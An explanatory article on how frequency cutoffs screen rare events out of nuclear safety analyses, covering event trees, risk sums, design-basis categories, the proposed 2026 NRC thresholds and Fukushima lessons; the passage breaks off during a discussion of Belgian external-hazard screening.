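# Frequency cutoffs that screen rare events out of safety analyses

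## What a frequency cutoff does in a safety analysis

A safety analysis is a study of what could go wrong in a facility or machine, how often, and with what harm. A frequency cutoff is a stated frequency below which the analyst drops an event from the study or moves it to a category with weaker requirements. Nuclear regulators, aviation authorities and other bodies use such cutoffs. American reactor analysts use values around one in a million per year to decide which outside hazards to model. In aircraft certification, the best-known figure is about one in a billion per flight hour, for failures that would probably destroy the aircraft.

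A frequency cutoff screens events one at a time, but the danger of a plant or an aircraft comes from all its possible accidents combined.

### From hazard to event sequence

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause an event that damages equipment. Earthquakes, floods and fires are all hazards. How much risk a hazard poses depends on the protection against it. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the example of crossing the ocean by rowboat or by the liner Queen Elizabeth. The ocean is the same hazard on both trips, but the risk is far greater in the rowboat.

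An initiating event is the first disturbance that could lead to an accident. It differs from a hazard, such as an earthquake, which can produce several initiating events, each with its own frequency. In the NRC's example, a mild earthquake, with ground acceleration of a tenth of gravity, typically leads operators to shut down the reactor, and that shutdown is the initiating event. For an earthquake with three or five times that acceleration, analysts typically assume that the plant loses grid power, and that loss is the initiating event.

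An event sequence is an initiating event together with the later successes and failures of equipment and people that determine its outcome. An event tree is a diagram of all the sequences that can start with one initiating event, with a branch at each system that may work or fail. In the NRC's teaching example, the initiating event is a parachute jump. The main chute opens or fails, and if it fails, the reserve chute opens or fails.

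The example has no numbers, so suppose a club makes 10,000 jumps a year, the main chute fails once in 1,000 jumps, and the reserve fails once in every 100 times that the main chute fails.

| Sequence | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main chute opens | 10,000 × 0.999 | 9,990 |
| Main chute fails, reserve opens | 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.99 | 9.9 |
| Both chutes fail | 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.1 |

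The 10,000 is a frequency, an expected number of occurrences per unit of time. The other factors are probabilities, which have no unit and lie between zero and one. Multiplying the initiating frequency by the probability of each branch along the path gives the frequency of the sequence. Here the club should expect one death in ten years.

Each branch probability is conditional on what came before it. The 1 in 100 is the reserve's failure rate in jumps where the main chute has failed, which may differ a lot from its failure rate on a test bench. If one careless packer folds both chutes, the reserve will tend to fail when the main chute does. If this raises the reserve's conditional failure probability to 1 in 10, the club should expect a death every year, even though the main chute is as reliable as before. Engineers call the failure of several components from a shared cause a common-cause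 failure. An analyst who overlooks one and multiplies the two bench-test rates will get a frequency that is too low, perhaps low enough to fall under a cutoff.

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish a frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, even imaginary ones, from a probability, which is a degree of belief. Nobody can watch one reactor for a million years, so an analyst who puts an accident at one in a million per year holds a belief about a frequency, and ought to express it as a spread of possible values. The best estimate of a reactor's accident frequency might be below a cutoff even though there is a one-in-ten chance that the true frequency is above it.

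### Risk as a sum

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists event sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. If sequence i has frequency fᵢ and consequence cᵢ, the total risk is

R = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

If consequences are measured in deaths, R is the expected number of deaths per year. TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Definition of Risk* measures them in money, so its R is in euros per year. The parachute tree contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 deaths per year. Suppose the club's aircraft also crashes once in 1,000 years and kills the 20 people aboard. That adds 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 deaths per year, for a total of 0.12. The crash is a hundred times rarer than the double chute failure but accounts for a sixth of the risk.

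Reactor analysts often calculate only a simpler sum, the core damage frequency, which is the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. They get it by adding the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage. This treats all core damage accidents as equally severe, however much radioactivity escapes. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to a study of the Fukushima accident, describes this as the first of three levels of analysis. Level 2 estimates the size and timing of releases from the containment building. Level 3 estimates the resulting injuries, deaths and economic losses, so only a Level 3 analysis can give a sum in deaths or money.

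Kaplan and Garrick object to the sum because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". They define risk instead as the whole list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequence. Paté-Cornell (2025) likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes. The objection is a good one for anyone choosing between two designs, who may well care more about one accident that kills a thousand people than about a thousand accidents that kill one person each.

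The sum has a practical advantage for studying cutoffs, though, because it shows how much is lost by leaving out a sequence. The missing term is f × c, but a frequency cutoff tests only f.

### Three kinds of cutoff, and an acceptance limit

Safety analysts set numerical thresholds for several purposes, so a figure such as "one in a million per year" means little unless the reader knows its purpose.

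| Operation | When analysts apply it | What they compare with the number | What follows if the value is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category boundary | When assigning requirements | The frequency of one event or sequence | Weaker rules apply |
| Screening | Before detailed modelling | A rough estimate for one hazard or event | No detailed model of it |
| Truncation | During the calculation | The frequency of one combination of failures | The combination drops out of the total |
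| Acceptance limit | After the calculation | The total risk | The design or plant passes |

The best-known category boundary lies between design-basis and beyond-design-basis events. Designers must show, under conservative rules, that a plant can withstand every design-basis event using its highest-grade safety equipment. Beyond-design-basis accidents are possible, but designers did not fully consider them because, in a definition the NRC quotes, "they were judged to be too unlikely". Analysts still study these accidents, and PRAs of today's light-water reactors, the common type cooled by ordinary water, deal with almost nothing else. The requirements for proof and equipment quality are less strict for beyond-design-basis accidents than for design-basis events.

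The names of the categories vary even within one country. In a comparison of American nuclear terms, Fyffe (2026) matches the industry's "beyond design basis event" with the regulator's "highly unlikely" and the Department of Energy's "extremely unlikely". Fyffe also lists a further department category, "beyond extremely unlikely", which has no counterpart in the industry's or the regulator's terms.

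Screening is the decision, made before detailed modelling, that a hazard need not be modelled. *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a survey by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, describes three ways of doing it. An analyst may exclude a hazard by judgement or by rule, typically because it cannot affect the site, may exclude it if the chance of serious damage, given the event, is below a set threshold, or may pick a frequency and exclude whatever is rarer. To illustrate a pure frequency cutoff, the survey uses a meteorite more than 5 km across, which it assumes has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year of striking the Earth. An analyst might exclude anything less likely than that.

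Because screening comes before the event tree, the frequency estimate is usually rough, and the analyst may never have estimated the consequence. The Nuclear Energy Agency also found that, with few exceptions, the screening methods it reviewed ignore uncertainty. This omission matters most for rare external hazards, where the median, mean and upper bound of an estimate can differ widely. Whether a hazard is screened out may depend on which of these the analyst uses.

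A system can fail through many combinations of smaller failures. In the parachute example, a chute may stay shut because the rip cord breaks and the automatic release also fails, and the release may fail because its battery is dead. A reactor has thousands of components, which can combine in more ways than software can process. The analyst therefore sets a minimum frequency, called the truncation limit, and the program discards every combination below it.

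Anyone with the model can rerun it with a lower limit to check the effect of this kind of omission. According to the NRC, analysts should set the limit low enough, relative to the plant's total core damage frequency, that lowering it further leaves the total stable. This check does not work for a screened-out hazard, because the model contains nothing about it.

Unlike all of these, an acceptance limit applies to the total risk once it has been calculated, so setting one is a judgement about how much risk to bear, while setting a cutoff for single events is a judgement about what to count. The NRC describes an approach in which the analyst first sets quantitative criteria, such as a maximum core damage frequency, then uses a PRA to find out whether the plant meets them, and then examines the uncertainties, "especially those due to model incompleteness". Kaplan and Garrick doubt that a fixed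 limit makes sense, because they think no risk is acceptable in isolation and the acceptable one is whichever comes with the best available mix of cost, benefit and risk. A critic of fixed limits can still accept that limits and cutoffs involve different judgements.

A frequency cutoff can determine whether an activity meets a safety limit. Suppose the parachute club must stay below 0.11 deaths per year. Its risk is 0.12, so it fails. If the club's analyst first screens out every event rarer than once in 500 years, the analysis leaves out the aircraft crash, the calculated total falls to 0.10, and the club passes even though its actual risk is unchanged.

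### Why analysts need some cutoff

The list of conceivable events is endless. "Pipe break" alone covers breaks of every size and in every place, each with slightly different results. The Nuclear Energy Agency assumes that nobody can model all possible initiating events, and describes screening as the way to focus on those that are frequent and harmful enough to call for more protection.

Critics raised this problem with the Reactor Safety Study, the PRA of American nuclear plants that the NRC published in 1975. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase the criticism, the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept that the method has this limit but reject the conclusion that reactors should not be built, since an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete in the same way. Their reply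 works only if the unlisted accidents are about equally serious for every option, and they may not be.

Kaplan and Garrick's second reply is more constructive. They add a category called "other" to the list, for everything that nobody has thought of, and estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Their evidence is that no such event has happened yet. This is weak evidence, because T years without an event exclude (at 95% confidence) only frequencies above about 3/T. Ten thousand reactor-years without the event are compatible with a frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which is 300 times one in a million. Kaplan and Garrick also mention that they would have moved such an event onto the list if it had occurred, but they don't draw the consequence, which is that the count for "other" stays at zero however many surprises there have been. A better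 guide to the frequency of "other" would be how often earlier lists turned out to lack something important.

The NRC, by contrast, holds that nobody can quantify the uncertainty from incompleteness. The National Research Council requires a "complete" set of scenarios but allows that to mean all the important ones. An analyst would already need some estimate of the remaining scenarios to know that they are unimportant. A frequency cutoff doesn't help with unlisted events, because it can only screen out events that someone has identified and assigned a frequency.

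The other reason for a cutoff is that analysts have limited time. A month spent on meteorites can't be spent on the emergency diesel generators. Kaplan and Garrick make the same point about money, which might reduce risk more if it went to road safety or drinking water. This is a strong argument for neglecting some events, but strictly it favours neglecting those with the smallest f × c relative to the work of analysing them. It supports a cutoff on frequency alone only where the consequences are roughly equal, or where something limits how bad they can be.

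Sometimes an analyst can show that an event would add little or nothing to the total risk. For example, a tsunami cannot reach a plant far enough inland. For less clear cases, the analyst can use a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome and a frequency at least as high as any credible one, to show that the total would hardly change. Guidance that the NRC cites requires analysts to consider both frequency and outcome when they bound an event's risk. If they only need to screen the event out, the same guidance lets them use frequency, outcome or both, depending on the event.

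An event can also be left out of an analysis for reasons that have little to do with its frequency. Before 2011 TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had calculated a core damage frequency of about one in a million per reactor-year at full power. The National Research Council reports that the Japanese industry's PRAs covered only events that begin inside the plant. TEPCO's scenarios for a loss of power also assumed that a neighbouring reactor could supply electricity. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power, Units 1, 2 and 3 got none from their neighbours, and all three cores melted. The study's scope had excluded the tsunami from TEPCO's calculation, with the same effect on the total as if a frequency cutoff had removed it.

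Tsunamis added zero to the total risk calculated for Fukushima, just as they did for an inland plant, so readers could not distinguish the two cases from the total alone. When have analysts shown that the risk of an omitted event is small, and when have they only assumed it?

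## Design-basis and beyond-design-basis events in nuclear licensing

In the 1950s and 1960s, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, expected each applicant for a reactor license to identify the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that a reasonable engineer would think possible, and to show that it would not seriously harm people living nearby. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually a sudden break in the largest coolant pipe. Applicants could ignore anything worse, such as the bursting of the reactor vessel, because engineers considered it not credible, and they did not have to estimate the frequency of either event.

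### From credible accidents to event categories

The Commission's 1962 siting rule required applicants to assume a release of radioactive material at least as dangerous as that from any credible accident. In practice, they assumed that much of the core had melted inside an intact containment building. They then had to show that a person at the site boundary for two hours would receive no more than 25 rem, about forty times what an average American receives in a year from all sources. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of rule changes proposed in July 2026, keeps both the assumed release and the 25 rem figure.

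F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, argued in 1967 that there is no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones, because an "incredible" accident is often a series of ordinary breakdowns and a "credible" one may be extremely improbable. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 supported this argument, finding that small leaks and everyday disturbances, followed by further failures, contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than the large pipe break on which designers had focused. Farmer proposed instead to plot each accident by its frequency and the size of its release, and to require that larger releases be rarer.

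By then American regulators had begun to use the term "design-basis accidents", but they still chose them largely by judgement. Applicants have traditionally taken their design-basis events from Chapter 15 of the NRC's Standard Review Plan, whose list suits large light-water reactors but can fit other designs poorly. The main definitions section of the NRC's reactor regulations, 10 CFR 50.2, uses the term "design basis events" to determine which equipment counts as safety-related. The NRC acknowledges that the section defines neither that term nor "beyond design basis event".

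### What changes when an event crosses the line

Safety-related equipment is what a plant needs to survive its design-basis events, and it must meet the strictest requirements. The owner must apply full quality assurance, which means documented control over design, purchasing, manufacture and testing. The owner must also follow industry codes and show that electrical parts would keep working in the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. When analyzing a design-basis event, the applicant normally counts only on safety-related equipment, assumes one further component fails, and picks assumptions that make the outcome look worse than it probably would be.

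The treatment of a beyond-design-basis event is less strict. The NRC describes it in slides, also titled *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), for a public meeting in August 2026. The analyst assumes realistic conditions and may count on all the plant's equipment, safety-related or not, except what the event has disabled. Best-estimate calculations are acceptable if the analyst also examines the main uncertainties and any cliff-edge effects. A cliff-edge effect is a large jump in consequences from a small change in conditions, as when water rises a few centimetres above a door sill and floods the switchgear behind it.

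Whether an event is analyzed conservatively or realistically can decide whether a plant passes. American rules limit the fuel's metal cladding to 2,200°F in a loss-of-coolant accident. Suppose a conservative calculation for a pipe break gives 2,250°F and a realistic one gives 1,900°F. If the break is a design-basis event, the conservative result applies, and the owner has to change the plant or improve the analysis. If the break is beyond the design basis, the realistic result applies, and the owner can leave the plant as it is, provided the limit is the same.

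Reclassifying an event can also change the equipment a plant uses. If one event is the only reason a pump is classified as safety-related, moving that event beyond the design basis allows the owner to buy a cheaper commercial pump. The commercial pump may be just as good, but if it is less reliable, every other accident sequence that involves it becomes slightly more frequent, including sequences whose frequencies are far from the cutoff.

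There is still a reasonable case for a middle category. The NRC first considered adding events such as a total loss of alternating current to the design basis, but decided against it because its regulatory experience suggested that plants could handle them adequately without meeting all the design-basis requirements. If owners had to use safety-related equipment for every conceivable event, they would spend a great deal of money on very small risks.

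### The industry's numerical bins

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American industry's trade association, set numerical frequency ranges for the categories in *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (2019), usually known as NEI 18-04. The NRC endorsed the method in 2020 for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant.

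| Category in NEI 18-04 | Frequency per plant-year | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | Above 10⁻² | More than once in 100 years |
| Design-basis event | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² | Once in 100 to 10,000 years |
| Beyond-design-basis event | 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | Once in 10,000 to 2 million years |

These frequencies apply to whole event sequences, which the analyst groups into families of similar sequences. Suppose a coolant pump seizes once in 200 years, or 5 × 10⁻³ per year, and the backup cooling system fails one time in 100. The sequence in which the backup works has a frequency of about 5 × 10⁻³ per year and is a design-basis event. The sequence in which it fails has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year and is beyond the design basis. If the designer adds a second backup that fails one time in 1,000, the sequence in which both backups fail has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per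 year, below the lowest bin. The added protection justifies this lower frequency, provided that the two backups fail independently.

NEI also sets a target for consequences. The permitted dose at the site boundary rises from 1 rem for a sequence at 10⁻² per year to 25 rem at 10⁻⁴ and 750 rem, which would kill most people, at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Multiplying each dose by its frequency gives 0.01, 0.0025 and about 0.0004 rem per year. So the target becomes stricter as accidents become rarer and worse, which partly addresses Kaplan and Garrick's objection to the simple sum. Applicants must separately show that the total risk from all sequences stays within limits.

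NEI classifies a sequence by its mean frequency, but if the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimate crosses a category boundary, the applicant evaluates the sequence under the rules of both categories. For example, a sequence with a mean of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a 95th percentile of 2 × 10⁻⁴ has to meet the design-basis requirements as well as the weaker beyond-design-basis ones. This is sensible because the estimate is too uncertain to place the sequence in a single category.

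Sequences below 5 × 10⁻⁷ are excluded from the events on which the licence is based, but they stay in the PRA. The applicant uses them to look for cliff-edge effects and to judge the plant's defence in depth, the principle that several independent layers of protection should separate the fuel from the public. The cutoff equals the NRC's benchmark for an individual neighbour's yearly risk of early death from a reactor accident. One excluded sequence could not exceed that benchmark even if it were certain to kill the neighbour, but ten together could. The comparison also does not cover harms with no fixed limit, such as the area of land that people have to abandon.

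### Design levels for natural hazards

For natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes, a frequency cutoff usually sets the size of the event that a plant must withstand. A hazard curve shows how often events at the site exceed each size. The designer picks a frequency and uses the curve to find the corresponding size.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects designers to plan for natural hazards with a conservatively estimated exceedance frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year. For faults that start inside the plant, the cutoff is 10⁻⁵ per year. One justification for the difference is that written records of floods and earthquakes go back a few centuries at most, so an estimate of the 100,000-year flood is largely extrapolation. Because this uncertainty calls for a larger margin, the regulator also expects operators to analyse hazards above the design level and show that slightly exceeding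 it would not greatly worsen the consequences.

A plant designed for a hazard level that is exceeded with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year has a 0.6% chance of experiencing a larger hazard over 60 years of operation. For ten such plants at independent sites, the chance that at least one does is about 6%. Both figures are for only one type of hazard.

The frequency used in American practice varies with the hazard. NRC guidance for tornado and hurricane winds uses an exceedance frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year, a thousandth of the British figure of 10⁻⁴. A building that already has thick concrete walls is relatively easy to design for high winds, so the choice of 10⁻⁷ may reflect the cost of protection as much as the danger.

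### The American changes of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC published 10 CFR Part 53, an optional licensing route for advanced reactors. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, the rule's safety criteria refer to "design-basis accidents" and to other events in the licensing basis. The NRC's 2024 draft for comment divided those other events into anticipated, unlikely and very unlikely event sequences, and defined each in words. A companion guide, the NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, guides applicants from initiating events to event sequences and then to licensing events. Part 53 thus follows the same general approach as NEI 18-04.

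Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, criticized an early draft in *Comments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 53 Preliminary Proposed Rule Language* (2022). He supported a focused revision but wanted the NRC to revisit its "crude and archaic metrics of health risk" and to close gaps that the Fukushima accident had exposed. Those metrics include the dose criteria and health objectives that determine how much harm is acceptable within each category, so his objection would apply wherever the frequency boundaries were drawn.

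The summer proposal would affect many more applicants, because it would change Parts 50 and 52, the NRC's standard licensing routes. Section 5(h) of President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, directed the NRC to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" so that safety assessments would focus on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC responded by proposing to define "design-basis event" and "beyond-design-basis event" in 10 CFR 50.2. A design-basis event would be an initiating event with a frequency at or above a threshold that gives "an appropriate level of safety" and that the NRC accepts. A beyond-design-basis event would be an initiating event with a frequency below that threshold but at or above a second one, the "threshold for credibility". The term would also cover any other event that a regulation specifically requires the plant to consider.

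The definitions contain no numbers; those are in DG-1454, a draft guide the NRC issued with the proposal. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that reviews proposed safety standards for the NRC, gives the numbers in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman.

| | NEI 18-04 | DG-1454 |
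|---|---|---|
| What the analyst sorts | Event sequences | Initiating events |
| Unit of frequency | Per plant-year | Per reactor-year |
| Lower limit of the design basis | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Lower limit of beyond-design-basis events | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Value that decides the category | Mean, with a check on the range | 95% upper confidence bound |
| Treatment below the lowest limit | Stays in the PRA for further checks | None, unless another rule requires it |

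Whether frequency is measured per reactor-year or per plant-year matters for plants with several small reactors. At a station with twelve reactors, an initiating event with a frequency of 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year at each reactor falls below the DG-1454 cutoff, although its frequency across the station is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per plant-year, or about once in 93,000 years.

#### Why initiating events?

The NRC says it sorts by initiating event to avoid adding a burden on applicants, who would usually need a full risk assessment to find the frequency of a sequence. Part 50 does not require one. Sorting this way also prevents an applicant from moving a pump seizure into a rarer category by adding backup systems, because the category depends only on how often the pump seizes. Initiating events also appear in operating records, so their frequencies are easier to estimate than those of severe sequences, most of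 which have never happened.

The disadvantage of classifying events by the frequency of the initiating event is that it doesn't account for their consequences. Two events at 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year both count as non-credible under DG-1454, even if one only stops the turbine and the other breaks open the containment building. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judged the overall approach "viable" but suggested adding acceptance criteria for consequences within each category, as NEI 18-04 does.

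The siting guidance in the same package already takes consequences into account. As the committee explains, equipment whose failure would have worse consequences has to withstand rarer natural events. The NRC could have applied that principle to initiating events as well.

#### The 95% bound and the limits of counting

DG-1454 handles uncertainty more cautiously than a rule based on best estimates would, because greater uncertainty about an event's frequency makes the event harder to exclude. Suppose an event has a median estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year and a 95% upper bound ten times higher, at 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the distribution is lognormal, as is usually assumed, the mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The median and the mean are both below 10⁻⁴, but the event belongs to the design basis because the upper bound is above 10⁻⁴.

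It is much less clear that the lower threshold can be "data-backed". The 3/T bound that limits Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category applies here too, so showing by counting that an event's frequency is below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year takes 3 million reactor-years without one. The world's reactors have accumulated about 20,000, which gives a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for an event that has never happened. That is too high even to take the event out of the design basis. An applicant who wants to call such an event non-credible must therefore rely on a model, component data or expert judgement, and the 95% bound will then reflect only the uncertainties that the analyst thought to include.

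#### Which events would move?

The committee discussed the practical effects on 8 July 2026 (NRC transcript, *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, 2026). Kevin Coyne of the NRC said that staff had compared the thresholds with the record of initiating events at American plants. Most of the events in Chapter 15 would stay where they are, but a rod ejection, in which a control rod shoots out of the core and the power surges, would probably move down.

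Some rarer events would become design-basis events. Coyne gave the example of losing a safety-related electrical bus, which distributes power to important equipment and fails about once in 1,000 years. He said existing plants would find it difficult to treat this as a design-basis event, while plants that rely on passive cooling probably would not. Existing plants may choose whether to adopt the definitions, but the NRC's Jacqueline Tulip said the intent is for them to adopt the whole approach or none of it. Otherwise, owners could adopt only the changes that relax their requirements.

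DG-1454 also keeps certain events in the design basis regardless of their frequency, including any single control-system failure or operator input that could put the plant into an undesirable state.

Under a proposed section 50.46a, plants could apply to treat pipe breaks above a "transition break size" as beyond-design-basis accidents. In a pressurized water reactor, that is roughly the size of the largest pipe attached to the main coolant loops, so a complete break of a main loop, the original maximum credible accident, would be beyond the design basis. Owners using this option would have to inspect a sample of welds in the larger pipes, maintain leak detection and show that their plant changes meet risk criteria. They would still have to analyse the large breaks, but could rely on equipment that is not safety-related in those analyses. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes separate draft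 guidance under which NRC staff could treat breaks at certain locations as beyond the design basis.

#### Arguments over excluded events

The NRC says the new definitions could eliminate some events from consideration as non-credible. Its August slides list "No regulatory treatment" for events below the last threshold. Swedish criteria for existing plants, by contrast, put events rarer than 10⁻⁶ per year in a category with its own release limit, 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137. Only a "residual risk" beyond that category has no specific limit.

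Supporters of the change, including the NRC staff who drafted it, expect fewer disputes over which events an unusual design has to address. Mike Franovich of the NRC told the committee that applicants and staff spend a lot of time "inefficiently debating" whether a design needs exemptions from rules written for other reactors. The concern is valid because a sodium-cooled reactor can have accidents that a list for water-cooled plants leaves out, and it may be immune to some that are on the list.

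Committee member Robert Martin worried at the meeting that the numbers could turn safety assessment into a "checkbox". He noted that regulators had written some of the older requirements because the frequencies were so uncertain. In its letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards questioned DG-1454's treatment of compliance with Part 50 or 52 as inherently sufficient for defence in depth. The committee accepted this for large light-water reactors but saw no obvious reason why it would hold for advanced designs, because the NRC based its specific beyond-design-basis rules on the operating experience of water-cooled plants. It asked for clearer guidance and for a separate assessment where compliance is not enough.

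The most serious objection to the proposed rule seems to be that, because it names particular events, it can only catch those somebody has already noticed. With a new type of reactor, people have had little time to notice the events specific to it.

Judi Greenwald, head of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes nuclear power, welcomed many of the NRC's summer proposals but called for guardrails to protect public health. She listed quality assurance, emergency preparedness and siting among the topics the group commented on, but not the event thresholds.

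The public comment period closed on 31 August 2026, and the NRC estimated that it would publish the final rule in December. The rule still appeared to be a proposal at the start of December. Applicants would have to use the definitions in applications made 180 days or more after the final rule takes effect. Even then, they could propose thresholds other than those in DG-1454, and the NRC could revise the guide without changing the regulation.

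### Rules that apply despite low frequency

Several requirements cover accidents that a frequency cutoff might otherwise remove. Most of them still depend on a frequency somewhere.

#### Failure to shut down and station blackout

An anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS, is an ordinary disturbance, such as a turbine trip, after which the control rods fail to enter the core. The NRC adopted a rule on it in 1984, a year after the automatic shutdown system failed twice in one week at the Salem plant in New Jersey. The rule, 10 CFR 50.62, requires owners to install specific equipment that works independently of the normal shutdown system. Pressurized water reactors, for example, need a separate means of starting the emergency feedwater pumps and tripping the turbine.

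Station blackout is the loss of all alternating current from the grid and the plant's emergency generators. Under 10 CFR 50.63, a plant must be able to withstand a blackout for a set time and then recover. The required time depends on the number and reliability of the generators, how often the site is likely to lose grid power, and how long the grid would probably take to return. For most American plants it was four or eight hours, while the blackout at Fukushima lasted for days.

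Both accidents begin with fairly common events. Turbines trip often, and American reactors lose grid power a few times in every hundred reactor-years. The accidents are rare because they also require a second failure. Thresholds for initiating events therefore can't be used to classify them, and the proposed scheme keeps these accidents only because other regulations name them.

Thomas Roberts, another committee member, pointed out at the July meeting that the ATWS rule rests on a frequency of 10⁻⁵, ten times higher than the new credibility threshold. The two figures are not fully comparable, because 10⁻⁵ describes a sequence and 10⁻⁶ an initiating event. According to the NRC transcript, Coyne said that applicants commonly use 10⁻⁵ when they request exemptions from the ATWS requirements, although staff do not decide on the number alone. A low enough estimate can therefore help remove a requirement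 that the NRC wrote for an event it already considered rare.

#### Mitigation after Fukushima

In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for external events beyond their design basis, and in 2019 it made the main requirements permanent in 10 CFR 50.155. Owners must assume that the plant has lost all alternating-current power and its normal access to cooling water, and must have a strategy for keeping the core, containment and spent fuel pool safe. They typically rely on portable pumps and generators, with connections ready for them and more equipment at regional depots. Owners must also plan for the loss of large areas of the plant to explosions or fire.

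The main requirement does not depend on the cause of the power loss or any estimate of its likelihood, so a portable pump may help in an accident that nobody predicted. Frequency still matters for protecting the equipment, because owners need only protect it against natural hazards as large as those in the plant's design basis. A flood well above that level could both cause the power loss and ruin the pumps needed to respond, unless the owner has chosen to store them somewhere safer.

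Regulators can also withdraw a requirement of this kind. Since 2009 the NRC has required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large commercial aircraft hitting the plant, an event outside the design basis. In April 2026 it gave that requirement a conditional expiry date (NRC, 2026).

#### European stress tests

After Fukushima, the European Union asked its nuclear operators to carry out "stress tests" of how each plant would handle earthquakes and floods above the design level, the loss of electrical power and cooling, and a severe accident. Operators had to assume that the layers of protection failed one after another, however unlikely that was, and report when the fuel would be damaged and what could prevent it. Teams from other countries reviewed the results in 2012. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part in the tests.

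Unlike a frequency estimate, this method can show an operator, for instance, that a plant can survive a flood two metres above the design level but not three, or that its batteries will last eight hours. Engineers can act on such findings without agreeing on the probability of the flood. But the tests alone could not determine how large a margin was enough, so the reviewers again used a frequency, recommending that countries reassess their plants against natural hazards with an exceedance frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year.

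#### Design extension conditions and practical elimination

In 2012, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards many countries use as a basis for their own, brought part of the old beyond-design-basis category into the design process. Its standard for new plants requires designers to consider "design extension conditions", which are accidents more severe than design-basis accidents or involving additional failures. These include accidents without serious fuel damage and accidents in which the core melts. Designers may use realistic analysis but must provide features to prevent or limit harm. The American manufacturer GE Vernova uses the category in a safety report for British regulators.

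Designers select these conditions using engineering judgement and both deterministic and probabilistic analysis. Frequency estimates help them decide which accidents to include, but a low estimate does not automatically exclude one. The designer of a new plant must plan for a melted core even if the calculated core damage frequency is tiny.

Some accidents, such as a rupture of the reactor vessel, a very fast surge in power or a core melt while the containment is open, are so severe that no containment could cope with them. The IAEA requires "practical elimination" of accidents that could lead to a large or early release. The designer must show either that the conditions for such an accident are physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, that they are extremely unlikely to arise.

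The second option could easily become another frequency cutoff. European regulators have tried to prevent this by insisting that a probability below a general value is not sufficient, and that designers must also add any further reasonably practicable protection. In the 1960s, for example, applicants excluded vessel rupture by calling it incredible. A designer who wants to exclude it now has to present evidence about the quality of the steel, the inspection of the welds, the pressures and temperatures the vessel will face, and the size of crack it could tolerate. A low calculated frequency can support that evidence but cannot replace it.

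## Screening and truncation inside nuclear risk models

Licensing categories determine what a designer has to prove, but a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is supposed to estimate the risk from rare accidents as well. Analysts still use frequency cutoffs to screen out hazards before building the model and to truncate combinations of failures when running it.

### From a long list to a short one

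Screening starts with a list of everything outside the plant that might threaten it. *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium* (Golovchuk and Van Opstal, 2018) covers 73 natural and 24 man-made hazards for two plants, Tihange on a river and Doel on a tidal estuary.

They began with criteria that need little or no calculation. Some hazards, such as sandstorms and snow avalanches, cannot happen close enough to either site to matter. Others, such as fog and humidity, cannot start an accident. Hail does less damage than tornado debris, which the buildings must already withstand. Extreme temperatures and rodent infestations develop slowly enough for staff to respond.

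The "too slow" criterion is valid only if the staff respond. Lin (2014), in *Insights from the Analyses of Other External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants*, explains that analysts cannot easily calculate a frequency for mussels or algae clogging the cooling water system. They usually screen out this hazard because operators can monitor the growth and treat it with chemicals. That reason does not hold at a plant that neglects the treatment.

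Some of these judgements also depend on a likelihood that analysts haven't quantified. Under IAEA guidance, analysts consider volcanic ash from sources up to 300 km away, and the West Eifel volcanic field in Germany is about 125 km from Tihange. Golovchuk and Van Opstal screened it out without giving an eruption frequency. They reasoned that most of the ash from an earlier eruption fell near the volcano and that the wind at Tihange usually blows in another direction.

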